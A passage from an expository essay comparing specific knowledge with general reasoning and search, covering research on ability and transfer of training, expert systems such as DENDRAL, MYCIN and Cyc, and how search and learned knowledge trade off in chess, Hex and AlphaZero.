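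Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, replied that Sackett's team had gone too far the other way. They cite evidence that the spread of ability scores among people in a job is typically about 70 per cent of the spread among applicants, and that this narrowing, called range restriction, affects studies of applicants and of existing employees about equally. Sackett's team answered in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* that they favour a correction when researchers know the spread of applicants' scores, but that this information is usually missing.

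Cucina and Hayes (2023) raised a more relevant objection in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*. The low figures come from supervisors' ratings, which also reflect office politics and how much of the work a supervisor sees. When they reanalysed Hunter's data, ability correlated .49 with performance on hands-on tests but only .27 with supervisors' ratings. They also found that job knowledge correlates .50 with ability, so an employer who tests knowledge is partly testing ability without meaning to. Both points are compatible with Hunter's chain from ability to knowledge to performance, and suggest that it is stronger than supervisors' ratings indicate.

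### Whether reasoning can be trained

If practice in one field improved a general ability to reason, it should also help in other fields, an effect psychologists call far transfer. This can easily fail to happen, as one of Ericsson's early experiments shows. After more than 200 hours of training, a college student could repeat 79 random digits instead of the usual seven. When the experimenters switched to letters during the training, he fell back to about six. He had learned ways of grouping digits, largely as running times, that didn't work for letters.

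Chess lessons looked more promising when Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined 24 studies in 2016. Pupils who took lessons gained about a third of a standard deviation more than other pupils on school and ability tests, equivalent to five IQ points. But hardly any of the studies gave the comparison group another new activity, so the gains might have come from extra attention or the excitement of something new. When Sala and Gobet later gave comparison groups lessons in draughts or Go, the chess pupils did no better than the others at mathematics. In a trial in 100 English primary schools, 30 hours of chess lessons had no effect on mathematics results a year later.

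Research on music lessons had similar results. In 2020 Sala and Gobet combined 54 studies covering nearly 7,000 children. The lessons appeared to help a little in studies where families chose the lessons and the other children were given no alternative activity. In studies that assigned children at random and gave the control group another activity, the effect was about zero.

Working-memory training should be the kind of practice most likely to transfer to other tasks, because it exercises a capacity that almost all reasoning uses. In a typical exercise, people watch a stream of letters and press a key when the current one matches the letter from two or three steps earlier. Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme reviewed 87 publications in 2016 and found that trained people got better at similar memory tasks but showed no convincing gains in reasoning, reading or arithmetic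 compared with active control groups.

Teaching people a general method has worked better than exercising a general capacity. A 1988 study by Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Richard Nisbett found that after two years of graduate school, students of psychology and medicine became much better at applying statistics to everyday problems, while chemistry students did not. Psychology and medicine both teach methods for dealing with uncertain evidence, and the students could recall those methods in situations their courses had never covered. This is transfer of procedural knowledge, like using the chessboard colouring on a new tiling puzzle.

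### What schooling adds

School appears to be an exception to all these failures. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 data sets in 2018, covering more than 600,000 people, and found that each extra year of education raised IQ scores by one to five points. Brighter children tend to stay in school longer, so they used studies that could allow for this. Some compared people born just before and after a change in the school-leaving age. Others compared children of nearly the same age who fell on either side of the cut-off for starting school.

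Higher scores could mean better reasoning or just more knowledge of the kind the tests reward. Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary examined this in 2015 using scores from about 1,100 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and a range of tests at about 70. The scores best fitted a model in which education improved particular skills directly and left the general factor unchanged. The study covered one group of people born in a single year, but its result agrees with the training studies.

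The training studies were also too short to rule out a general effect that builds slowly. A school year has roughly 900 hours of lessons. If those lessons add three IQ points at an even rate, 30 hours of chess at the same rate would add a tenth of a point, which no trial could detect. The experiments are good evidence against quick ways of improving general reasoning, but provide little evidence about what ten years of varied study might do.

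### Learning quickly and performing well

Suppose one trainee learns three useful things an hour and another learns two. After 1,000 hours, the first knows 3,000 things and the second knows 2,000. The second needs another 500 hours to reach 3,000. If performance depended only on knowledge, a researcher who tested the trainees when each knew 3,000 things would find no difference between them, even though the second had needed 50% more time.

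Evidence from training courses supports the idea that ability affects how fast people learn. Sackett and colleagues still regard ability as the best available predictor of success in long and expensive training, though they haven't re-examined the correction behind the usual figures. Cucina and Hayes cite a study of 26,097 trainees at ten US Navy training schools, which used a different correction and found a correlation of about .55 between ability and success in training.

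Once acquired, knowledge can outweigh a large difference in ability. In 1989 Wolfgang Schneider, Joachim Körkel and Franz Weinert gave a story about a football match to children who knew a lot or a little about football. Those who knew the game but had low scores on ability tests remembered and understood more of the story than high-scoring children who knew little about it. Among the football experts, ability made hardly any difference. But the children were using knowledge they already had. The experiment did not measure how long each child had taken to acquire it, or how they would have coped with an unfamiliar game.

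## Expert systems and hand-written knowledge

A programmer can add knowledge to a machine without changing how it reasons, which no psychologist can do with a person. AI researchers ran many versions of this experiment from the mid-1960s to the late 1980s by building expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as explicit statements, usually if-then rules.

### The General Problem Solver

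Newell and his colleague Herbert Simon had started with reasoning instead. Their 1958 *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* described the General Problem Solver, or GPS, which they wrote with the programmer Cliff Shaw. GPS uses a method called means-ends analysis. It finds a difference between the current state and the goal, then uses a table to choose an action that may reduce that difference (University of Texas at Austin, *General Problem Solver (GPS)*). If the action isn't possible yet, making it possible becomes a new goal.

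Suppose a monkey stands by a door, bananas hang out of reach in the middle of the room, and a box sits by the window. The monkey doesn't have the bananas, and the table lists "grab" for that difference. Grabbing requires standing on the box under the bananas, but the box is in the wrong place. The table lists "push" for that, and pushing requires being next to the box, so the monkey must first walk to the window. Working back from the goal produces a plan to walk, push, climb, and then grab.

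The same procedure worked on other puzzles and on simple problems in logic and calculus, but someone had to supply the possible states, the actions, the differences and the table for each new task. These are easy to specify for a monkey and a box, but deciding which differences matter is most of a chemist's job when identifying a molecule. GPS also had little basis for choosing among dozens of actions that might reduce the same difference, so on large problems it faced the usual combinatorial explosion.

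Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, concluded that general problem solvers were too weak to be the basis of high-performance programs. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) repeats an argument he and two colleagues made in 1971, that even people, the best general problem solvers known, perform poorly outside their specialities. A chess master, for example, is unlikely to be an expert algebraist. The research on transfer has since supported his claim about people, but that doesn't mean machines must have the same limits.

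### DENDRAL and the 43 million molecules

Feigenbaum's evidence came from DENDRAL, a program he began at Stanford in 1965 with the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. It worked out how the atoms in an organic molecule are connected, mainly using data from a mass spectrometer, which bombards a sample with electrons and records the masses of the charged fragments.

*Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference* (Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum, 1969) describes how DENDRAL worked in three steps. The program first looked in the data for signs of familiar groups of atoms, and listed which groups might be present and which could not be. It then generated every structure compatible with both lists. Finally, it predicted each candidate's spectrum, discarded the candidates whose predictions conflicted with the real spectrum, and ranked the rest. DENDRAL's chemical knowledge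 therefore determined how much it had to search.

Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, give figures for a molecule with 20 carbon atoms, 43 hydrogen atoms and one nitrogen atom, or C20H43N. They count the structures that remained as DENDRAL used each further source of knowledge:

| Source of knowledge | Structures left | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 | |
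| Valences (how many bonds each atom can form) | 14,715,814 | 2.9-fold |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectra | 1,284,792 | 11.5-fold |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 | 1.2-fold |
| Rules for interpreting NMR data | 1 | 1,074,648-fold |

Valences eliminate the most structures, about 28 million, but leave nearly 15 million to check. The rules applied last, which use nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), account for 79 per cent of the total reduction, measured on a logarithmic scale where each tenfold cut counts equally. NMR measures how atomic nuclei respond to radio waves in a magnetic field, which depends on the atoms around them. Even if the NMR rules had come first and rejected the same proportion of structures, only about 40 would have remained.

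The example does show the power of knowledge, as Lenat and Feigenbaum intend, but the two layers that eliminated the most candidates also used measurements of the particular sample. Valences and first principles, which apply to any sample with this formula, together reduced the possibilities only 3.5-fold, while the two layers that interpreted measurements reduced them about 12-million-fold. Without measurements, the program's rules would still have left about 12 million candidates, and a chemist could not have used the measurements without the rules. DENDRAL's success depended on both stored knowledge and fresh evidence, and the table can't show how much each contributed.

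DENDRAL also did well against people in a small test. On one problem it found the right structure and a postdoctoral chemist missed it. On another it missed the structure, while the chemist narrowed the answer to two possibilities, one of which was correct. The program took two to five minutes per problem, and the chemists took 15 to 40.

### How MYCIN reasoned

In the 1970s Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford built MYCIN, which advised doctors on treating blood infections and meningitis. It had several hundred rules and a separate, simple procedure for applying them, called an inference engine. The engine used backward chaining, which starts from a question and works back to the evidence that would answer it.

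Suppose a laboratory has grown bacteria from a patient's blood, and MYCIN has three relevant rules, simplified here:

- If the organism is gram-negative (a result of a staining test), rod-shaped and anaerobic, it is probably *Bacteroides* (certainty 0.6).
- If the organism grows only without air, it is probably anaerobic (0.8).
- If the infection entered through the gut and the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, the organism is probably *Bacteroides* (0.7).

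To identify the organism, MYCIN looks for rules that conclude what an organism is. It tries the first rule, which depends on the organism's stain and shape. No rule can infer these, so MYCIN prompts the doctor, who answers that the organism is a gram-negative rod. The first rule also depends on whether the organism is anaerobic. The second rule can determine that, so MYCIN prompts the doctor for whether the organism grew only without air, and the doctor answers yes.

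The engine now multiplies the certainties along the chain, which gives 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48, for *Bacteroides*. If the doctor's answers also satisfy the third rule, MYCIN removes 70 per cent of the remaining doubt, which gives 0.48 + 0.7 × 0.52, or about 0.84. The doctor can ask why MYCIN needs a piece of information, and it will display the rule it is working on.

All of this is general reasoning, in that the engine contains no medical knowledge. It is also very simple. Physics novices work backwards from the unknown in a similar way, yet MYCIN gave expert advice by reasoning like this.

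### Performance in the clinic and the factory

In 1979, Victor Yu and colleagues compared MYCIN with doctors on ten cases of meningitis. Eight outside specialists judged the treatments without knowing who had recommended them. They rated 65 per cent of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for five infectious-disease specialists at Stanford and 30 per cent for a medical student. MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two judgements out of 80, too small a lead to show that it was better than all of them. It performed about as well as specialists on a kind of case its builders had prepared it for, but doctors never used it routinely.

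A program called PUFF comes closer to a test of knowledge alone. Its builders kept MYCIN's inference engine but replaced the rules about infections with rules for diagnosing lung disease, so the new ability came from the new rules. Feigenbaum reports that they extracted 55 rules by studying 100 cases with a lung specialist, then tried PUFF on 150 new cases. It agreed with expert diagnoses in about 90 to 100 per cent of them, depending on the disease and on whether a difference of one degree of severity counted as agreement. The work took less than 50 hours with the specialist and less than 20 person-weeks of engineering.

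Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer, used an expert system on a much larger scale. John McDermott's R1, later known as XCON, checked customers' orders for missing parts and worked out how to arrange the components in their cabinets. It chained forwards, from the facts of the order to their consequences, and its rules nearly always determined the next step without trying alternatives. This made it one of the easy cases in which Newell thought knowledge could replace search. By 1986 XCON had processed about 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95 to 98 per cent, and the usual estimate is that it saved DEC $25 million a year.

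### The knowledge principle

Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded from such programs that a system performs with high competence "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear". They called this the knowledge principle. They accepted that much knowledge is compiled search. But because searches take a lot of computation and their results are easy to store, they expected a competent system to keep a great many results. They also thought that only a small part of this knowledge could be made general without losing most of its power.

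They proposed three thresholds. At the well-formedness threshold, a system knows just enough to state the problem. At the competence threshold, it performs like an ordinary practitioner. Up to that point, each added piece of knowledge is worth more than the last, and afterwards new knowledge mostly helps with rare cases. At the total expert threshold, the system can handle almost all of those rare cases. They claimed that for many useful tasks 50 to 1,000 rules are enough for competence, and that doubling that number takes a system much of the way to full expertise.

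The first threshold is hard to dispute, since nobody can solve a problem they can't state. The domino puzzle suggests that a good statement of the problem can be most of the solution. The evidence for the second threshold is weaker. Lenat and Feigenbaum's curve of performance against knowledge was a sketch, without measurements. In their DENDRAL example, successive layers of knowledge cut the possibilities 2.9-fold, 11.5-fold, 1.2-fold and a million-fold, so the benefit did not rise steadily. DENDRAL does support the weaker claim that one more piece of knowledge can suddenly make a hopeless search easy.

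The estimate of 50 to 1,000 rules fits PUFF and MYCIN. But engineers chose tasks that looked narrow enough for rules, and accounts of successful systems rarely mention abandoned projects. XCON began with fewer than 1,000 rules and had about 6,200 by 1987, because DEC kept introducing new products. Although a fixed number of rules may be enough for a task that stays the same, a task that keeps changing can need new rules indefinitely.

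Showing that performance comes *primarily* from specific knowledge requires comparing the effect of adding knowledge with the effect of improving the reasoning. PUFF shows what happens when the knowledge changes and the engine stays the same. Expert-system builders seldom kept the rules and substituted a much stronger engine, so they had good evidence that adding knowledge worked but much less evidence that improving the reasoning would not have worked.

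### Are reasoning strategies just more knowledge?

Lenat and Feigenbaum went further with their "Knowledge Is All There Is" hypothesis, which holds that intelligence needs no sophisticated, undiscovered method for deciding which step to take next. They argued that researchers already understood deduction, induction and analogy well enough for missing knowledge to be the main obstacle. They also argued that strategies for using knowledge are themselves knowledge, which a standard program can look up and apply.

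The first argument is a claim about AI in 1987 that later work could prove wrong. The second risks making the hypothesis true by definition. If a search procedure counts as knowledge, then a chess program given only the rules and a search procedure also succeeds through knowledge, and no experiment could show that reasoning mattered more.

The knowledge principle avoids this problem because it is about *specific* knowledge. It would be false if a few general methods, plus enough computation, did as well as a large body of facts and rules about the subject, even if those methods were also called knowledge. The claim that knowledge is all there is uses the word in a different sense, so evidence for the knowledge principle is not evidence for that claim.

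Lenat and Feigenbaum also point out that a solver that has to search must already know how to search, or know how to find out, and so on until something is simply known. This is correct, but it only shows that some stored knowledge is necessary. The amount may be small, since a search procedure that fits on a page can direct a week of computation.

A system also needs something to apply its knowledge. Lewis Carroll illustrated this in an 1895 story in which a tortoise accepts that A is true and that A implies B, but won't accept B. Achilles adds a premise that if both of these are true, then B must be true. The tortoise accepts that too, but still won't accept B. Adding premises never helps, because a written rule of inference has no effect until someone applies it. Lenat and Feigenbaum's standard program applies the rules, so even their view requires something besides knowledge, though they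 expected it to be simple.

### Why the rule bases were hard to extend

Expert systems worked well within the areas their rules covered but failed badly outside them, a weakness known as brittleness. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagine a skin-disease program that examines a ten-year-old car with reddish spots and diagnoses measles. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, gave a more worrying example from MYCIN's own field. If told that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic, which would probably kill the bacteria, but by then the patient would have died of dehydration.

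MYCIN's builders answered that doctors could supply the common sense themselves. That is reasonable for a program that assists doctors, but it means the blinded evaluation tested only part of a doctor's ability. The program did not have to detect that a question made no sense or that a patient needed something other than an antibiotic.

The knowledge was also slow to collect. Feigenbaum found that experts often could not explain how they did their work, because they knew more than they realized. Buchanan and colleagues give a condensed dialogue between a chemist and a programmer who are adding rules about ketones, a common class of organic compounds. The chemist says that three processes matter and that one of them happens in every case. At the next session he remembers two complications he had left out. The programmer has also misunderstood another process, and they need a long time to trace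 the resulting errors. The work was slow even with a willing expert and a narrow subject. The theory of mass spectra was a loose collection of principles and exceptions, so there was no textbook to copy the rules from.

Rules that work separately can give wrong results together. Suppose one expert writes a rule that fever suggests infection, with a certainty of 0.6, and another writes a rule that a raised line on the temperature chart suggests infection, also with a certainty of 0.6. MYCIN's arithmetic would give a combined certainty of 0.84, although both rules describe the same fever. Someone has to notice the overlap. PUFF's 55 rules form 1,485 pairs, which a person could check, but XCON's 6,200 rules form more than 19 million. About half of XCON's rules changed each year, and its maintainers reported in 1987 that it was becoming harder to change.

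### The breadth hypothesis and Cyc

Douglas Lenat thought that expert systems needed far more knowledge to overcome their brittleness. Lenat and Feigenbaum's breadth hypothesis states that intelligent performance in unexpected situations often requires both increasingly general knowledge and analogies with distant subjects. For example, an engineer who can't identify a fault in an unfamiliar circuit falls back on general electronics, then on what she knows about machines in general, and may finally try switching the circuit off and on. She might also remember how she once dealt with a broken-down car.

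Lenat began building Cyc in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, to supply that breadth. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd argued in *CYC* (1985) that a large enough knowledge base would also make new knowledge easier to add. If Cyc already contained a lot of knowledge about warfare, for example, it could suggest medical rules by treating an infection as an invasion.

His team went through encyclopedia articles sentence by sentence, looking mainly for what the writer had assumed every reader knew. Someone who reads "Napoleon died on St Helena. Wellington was saddened." immediately understands that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard about his death. To reach the same conclusion, a program needs facts too obvious for an encyclopedia to print: that the dead don't feel sadness, that people are saddened by events they learn of, and that causes come before effects.

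Lenat and Feigenbaum expected Cyc to need under a million frames, or structured entries for individual concepts, to reach full breadth. In one estimate, they multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames each. In another, they assumed four new memories an hour from birth to adulthood, for a total of about 800,000. They estimated that the work would take 200 person-years, $50 million and about ten years. They expected that Cyc would then know enough to learn faster by reading than its builders could type, and would eventually make discoveries.

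Reading never replaced manual entry as Cyc's main source of knowledge. According to Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project, Cyc eventually held about 30 million statements and had taken about 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Companies and government agencies found uses for it, and its knowledge base was probably the largest anyone had written by hand. But people were still adding to it decades later, and its knowledge never came close to human breadth.

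Cyc's builders published few comparisons of the same program with and without its broad knowledge, so the breadth hypothesis went largely untested. Project Halo, run in the early 2000s, provides some evidence. Three teams, one of them from Lenat's company, each built a system that encoded about 70 pages of a chemistry syllabus and then answered new exam questions. All three systems did respectably, but Cyc's large stock of general knowledge gave it no visible advantage. But the questions were about chemistry, and breadth is supposed to help most with unexpected problems. The project also put the cost of encoding at around $10,000 a page.

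### What McCarthy and Smith objected to

McCarthy agreed that expert systems needed common sense, and had been calling for programs that had it since the 1950s. In 1987 he told Lenat and Feigenbaum that AI researchers had always accepted the need for specialist knowledge, so their principle had to be a stronger claim than that. He doubted that one could broaden a program just by adding to it. For example, MYCIN had no way to represent events happening over time. McCarthy guessed that handling time would require a new foundation rather than just more rules, but that its builders could move most of the old rules to it.

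He also asked how a program would combine subjects it had stored separately. Suppose it knows about horses and about children's birthday parties, and somebody suggests bringing a horse to a party. No stored entry covers horses at parties, so the program has to work out whether the horse suits the children's ages, whether they should take turns and what to do about a frightened child. McCarthy thought this required logic or something equivalent. Cyc's developers later replaced much of the original frame system with a logical language and divided its statements into separate contexts, which suggests he was right about the need for a logical foundation.

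Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, made a deeper objection in his 1991 essay "The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia". He complained that Lenat and Feigenbaum went straight from sweeping hypotheses to engineering plans, without a theory of what knowledge is or how symbols come to have meaning. A sentence in an encyclopedia means something to a reader who lives in the world and can tell what its words refer to. Its meaning also depends on who is using it, when and for what. On this view, a program with a million entries would contain a very good reference book but would not understand what was in it.

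Smith identified a real gap, but it is unclear what his objection predicts. If he meant that a system must act in the world before it can answer questions like the one about Wellington, language models that learned from text are strong evidence against him. He may instead have meant that answering correctly isn't the same as knowing, in which case a program's performance can't show whether he was right.

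### Knowledge or handwriting

The history of Cyc is much stronger evidence against writing knowledge by hand than against the importance of knowledge. Lenat originally budgeted 200 person-years for a million frames, or about 24 minutes per frame. That is 180 times the time people need to learn a chunk, according to chunking theory, though a frame holds more than a chunk. People also learn patterns they can't describe, so an interviewer can't write them down.

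Lenat and Feigenbaum considered letting the program learn for itself, but they thought a system that knew very little would learn very slowly, so people would have to write the first large body of knowledge by hand. This turned out to be wrong, as neural networks have since learned an enormous range of facts from text, starting with almost no built-in knowledge of the world. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has argued that building in human knowledge tends to lose to general methods that use more computation. But a network can use a general method to learn a great deal of specific knowledge, so his argument is compatible with the knowledge principle if the knowledge is learned rather than written by hand.

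The brittleness of expert systems partly supports Lenat and Feigenbaum. MYCIN would have done better on cholera if its rules had included the fact that the disease kills by dehydration, and how quickly. But it would also have needed some way to work out that this fact mattered more than the choice of antibiotic, and to plan a treatment over time.

Cyc's builders had the same problem on a larger scale. One general procedure was far too slow at reasoning over millions of statements, so they added separate reasoning programs for particular kinds of question. By 2023 Cyc had more than 1,000 of them. Lenat and Feigenbaum would have counted each program as another piece of procedural knowledge. But they had expected a standard program to apply whatever Cyc knew, and drawing conclusions from that knowledge also took decades of work.

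## Search and stored knowledge in game programs

Researchers can change either a game program's search depth or its knowledge, keep the other fixed, and play the two versions against each other. Expert-system builders seldom had a test that isolated one factor so well.

### How a chess program chooses a move

A traditional chess program builds a search tree by listing its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on up to a depth limit. An evaluation function then scores each final position. The program works backwards from these scores, assuming that it will always pick the best move for itself and that the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the program.

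For decades programmers wrote the evaluation function by hand as a weighted sum. Suppose a rook counts 5, a knight 3 and each available move 0.1. If White has won a rook for a knight but has six fewer moves available than Black, the position scores 5 − 3 − 0.6, or 1.4 in White's favour. These features and weights are stored knowledge, and search makes up for some of their crudeness. A program that looks one move ahead may capture a defended pawn with its queen, because that puts it a pawn up. If it looks two moves ahead, the same evaluation function counts the loss of the queen.

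Programs can also skip much of the tree. If one move keeps the game level, and the first reply to another move wins a rook for the opponent, the program need not examine the other replies to that second move. This method, alpha-beta search, gives the same answer as a full search. It can cut the 1.8 billion lines of a six-move search to about 86,000, but only if the program examines the best moves first, which takes knowledge.

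The Elo scale measures playing strength. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, her expected score per game, counting a draw as half, is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). A 200-point lead gives an expected score of about 0.76, and a 400-point lead gives about 0.91. Only differences between ratings matter, so one can't usually compare ratings from separate experiments.

### What one more move of lookahead is worth

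In 1982 Ken Thompson played versions of his chess machine Belle against each other, with search depths that differed by one ply, a single move by one side. Between three and eight plies, each extra ply added an average of 246 Elo points. A second experiment the next year gave 217, and other teams found gains of about 195 to 232 with their own programs. The gains did not clearly shrink with depth, so making a chess program faster seemed to be the way to improve it.

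Heinz (2000) pointed out in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* that these matches were too short to support that conclusion. Thompson's matches had 20 games each. If the deeper program scores 75 per cent over 20 games, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 56 to 94 per cent, or an advantage of 42 to nearly 480 rating points. Heinz played nearly 15,000 games between versions of Fritz 6, a strong commercial program. Searching seven plies instead of six was worth 169 points, but searching 12 instead of 11 was worth only 84. The deeper version lost about 11 per cent of its games at most depths, but its wins fell from 56 per cent in the shallowest match to 36 per cent in the deepest as more games ended in draws.

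Experiments in checkers and Othello had already shown diminishing returns from deeper search. Junghanns and Schaeffer argued that chess only appeared to be an exception. *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (1997), a companion paper they wrote with colleagues, attributed this appearance to the many errors that chess programs still made when searching up to nine plies. Self-play games were also unusually long, which gave the program that searched deeper more chances to profit from a mistake.

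A simple model shows how frequent mistakes can hide diminishing returns from deeper search. Suppose each extra ply cuts a program's chance of a losing mistake to a quarter, from 8 per cent per move to 2, then to 0.5, then to 0.125, so that each ply prevents fewer mistakes than the last. Suppose also that games last 60 moves a side and the first mistake loses. The 2 per cent program scores 80 per cent against the 8 per cent program, because nearly every game contains a mistake and the weaker program usually makes the first one. The score against a program one ply shallower then falls to 73 per cent with the next ply and 59 per cent with the one after, because more games contain no mistakes and end in draws. Heinz doubted that the evidence for this account would survive statistical testing, but Fritz's falling scores and rising draws fit it well.

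The checkers experiments, like the early chess ones, used too few games. Fierz (2003, *In chess we will reach diminishing returns just like in Checckers 1994*) calculated that 40-game matches were too short to give significant results, but thought the conclusion was correct after repeating the experiment.

Junghanns and Schaeffer's trade-off curve for knowledge and search connects programs of equal strength, as Newell's curves for preparation and deliberation do. The curve bends because deeper search brings diminishing returns. At three plies, a program can make up for a poor evaluation function by searching a fourth. At 12 plies, another ply still multiplies the computation several times but adds much less strength, so improving the evaluation function is often more efficient. Guid and Bratko ran three programs on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and found that the pattern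 of diminishing returns varied with the program's knowledge, as measured by the quality of its evaluation function.

### Deep Blue on the curve

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, with two wins, one loss and three draws. It examined about 200 million positions a second, while Kasparov examined perhaps two. The match was close, so the two players belong near opposite ends of the same trade-off curve between search and knowledge. On these rough figures, Kasparov's knowledge made up for a hundred-million-fold disadvantage in search speed, which fits the results of the memory experiments on chess masters.

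Deep Blue was famous for its speed, but it also had a lot of stored knowledge. Its evaluation function had about 8,000 features, and its builders added tables of endgame positions and an opening book prepared with grandmasters. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version in 1996. Before the rematch, the team more than doubled the number of chess chips and added features to the evaluation function, so its better result doesn't show which change mattered more. The six-game rematch was also too short to establish that Deep Blue was the stronger player.

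### How AlphaZero turns search into knowledge

Endgame tables are stored knowledge produced entirely by search. To build one, a computer starts from finished games and works backwards, marking each earlier position as a win, loss or draw. Chinook, the program that won the World Man-Machine Championship in checkers in 1994, had a table of results for all 444 billion positions with eight or fewer pieces. During a game, it could look up the result of such a position instead of searching for it.

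A complete table for chess would be impossibly large, but a neural network can store an approximation. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, did this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi separately. Its network takes in a position and produces a probability for each move, **p**, and an expected result, *v*, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network starts with random parameters, and its builders supply only the rules. Training then repeats three steps:

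1. **The network proposes and search improves.** Before each move, the program runs hundreds of simulations. Each one follows a path down the search tree, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good results so far, or that have had few visits. At a new position, the network's estimate *v* goes back up the path and updates the average results there.
2. **The program plays.** It chooses a move according to how many visits each received, and continues against itself until the game ends with a result, *z*.
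3. **The network learns.** Training adjusts the parameters so that **p** moves towards the shares of visits, **π**, and *v* moves towards *z*.

Suppose the network gives a pawn capture a probability of 60 per cent and a defensive move 30 per cent. After 100 simulations, the capture has 80 visits and an average result of 0.1, while the defence has 15 visits and an average of 0.2. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) uses a version of AlphaZero's rule that adds a bonus to each move's average, equal to 1.5 times the move's probability, times the square root of the total visits, divided by one plus the move's visits. The capture scores 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.6 × 10/81, or 0.21. The defence scores 0.2 + 1.5 × 0.3 × 10/16, or 0.48, so it gets the next simulation.

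By the end of the search, the defence might have 70 per cent of the visits and the capture 25 per cent. Training then shifts the network's probability for the defence from 30 per cent towards 70, and for the capture from 60 per cent towards 25. When a similar position comes up again, the network will give the defence a higher probability than the capture before any search, so the same number of simulations will start from a better first guess.

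Training minimises (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖². The first term measures the error in the predicted result. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match those produced by the search. The last discourages very large values of the parameters θ.

A network can improve by copying a search that relies on that same network, because the rules of the game supply new information. Early on, the network's estimates are worthless, but some games reach checkmate, and the rules give the correct result. The network learns to recognise positions shortly before checkmate, so later searches can stop at those positions and still get a useful estimate. The network then learns to judge earlier and earlier positions, much as an endgame table is built backwards from checkmate.

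In AlphaZero, search and stored knowledge are two stages of one process. Search produces better judgements than the network can make alone, training stores them in the network, and the next search uses them. The network improves only if the search adds something to what it can already produce. Braun tried to save computation by searching less in positions that seemed easy. The shorter searches still agreed fairly well with deeper ones, but the networks trained on them were roughly 60 to 100 Elo points weaker. One explanation is that the short searches mostly reproduced what the network would have chosen without searching.

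After about four hours of training on thousands of specialised processors, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program. In a 100-game match, it won 28 games and drew the rest. It examined only 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, although each of its neural-network evaluations needed far more arithmetic than Stockfish's weighted sum. Critics objected that Stockfish had no opening book and a fixed minute for every move. DeepMind later ran 1,000 games under fairer conditions, and AlphaZero won 155 and lost six. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network trained on the results of searches, so Stockfish now also stores knowledge gained from search.

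### An exchange rate between training and search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much search a better-trained network can replace. Jones used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. Following AlphaZero's method, he trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. He then tested snapshots on the largest board with search trees of 1 to 512 nodes (positions).

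For every tenfold increase in training compute, a program needed about a fifteenth of the test-time compute to reach the same strength. This trade-off held until the search was down to one node, where the program plays directly from the network's output.

Suppose a network needs 450 nodes per move to reach a certain rating. With ten times the training it needs 450/15, or 30 nodes, and with a hundred times the training, 30/15, or two. Another tenfold increase would in theory reduce this to about an eighth of a node, but the network can't search less than one node. Once it reaches that minimum, further training can only make it stronger.

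Whether it is worth training a program more so that it can search less depends on how much it will play. Suppose the original training takes a million units of compute, searching each node takes one unit, and the network stays the same size. The first tenfold increase in training uses an extra 9 million units and saves 420 per move, so it takes about 21,000 moves to recover the extra compute. The second uses an extra 90 million and saves only 28 per move, so it takes about 3.2 million moves. More training therefore makes sense for a popular website, but someone who wants to play a single game is better off with more search.

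Jones was surprised that training could replace search so easily, since search during play seemed to need much less compute. He suggests that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network across all the positions it might meet. Training compute in his experiments also included search, with a 64-node tree for each move of self-play, so the exchange rate is partly between search done in advance and search done during play. The rate comes from one small game in which the best programs play perfectly, and there is no reason to expect exactly the same rate in chess.

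### The same network with and without search

Braun's 2026 chess study shows how much search adds to a single trained network. He trained a network of 6.3 million parameters from scratch on one computer with eight graphics processors. The final run took two and a half days and cost about $43 in rental, and included 3.25 million games and an estimated 100 billion simulations. He then tested the finished network against versions of Stockfish with fixed search limits:

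| Searches per move | Elo | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Search added 1,593 Elo points without changing any parameters. By the Elo formula, the version with 100,000 searches should score more than 99.9 per cent against the one with none. But the returns diminish quickly, and half of the gain came from the first 100 searches. Each rating comes from a 100-game match and has a margin of error of roughly 50 points. The longer searches also examined several branches in parallel, which Braun found can slightly weaken play, so the last gains may be slightly underestimated.

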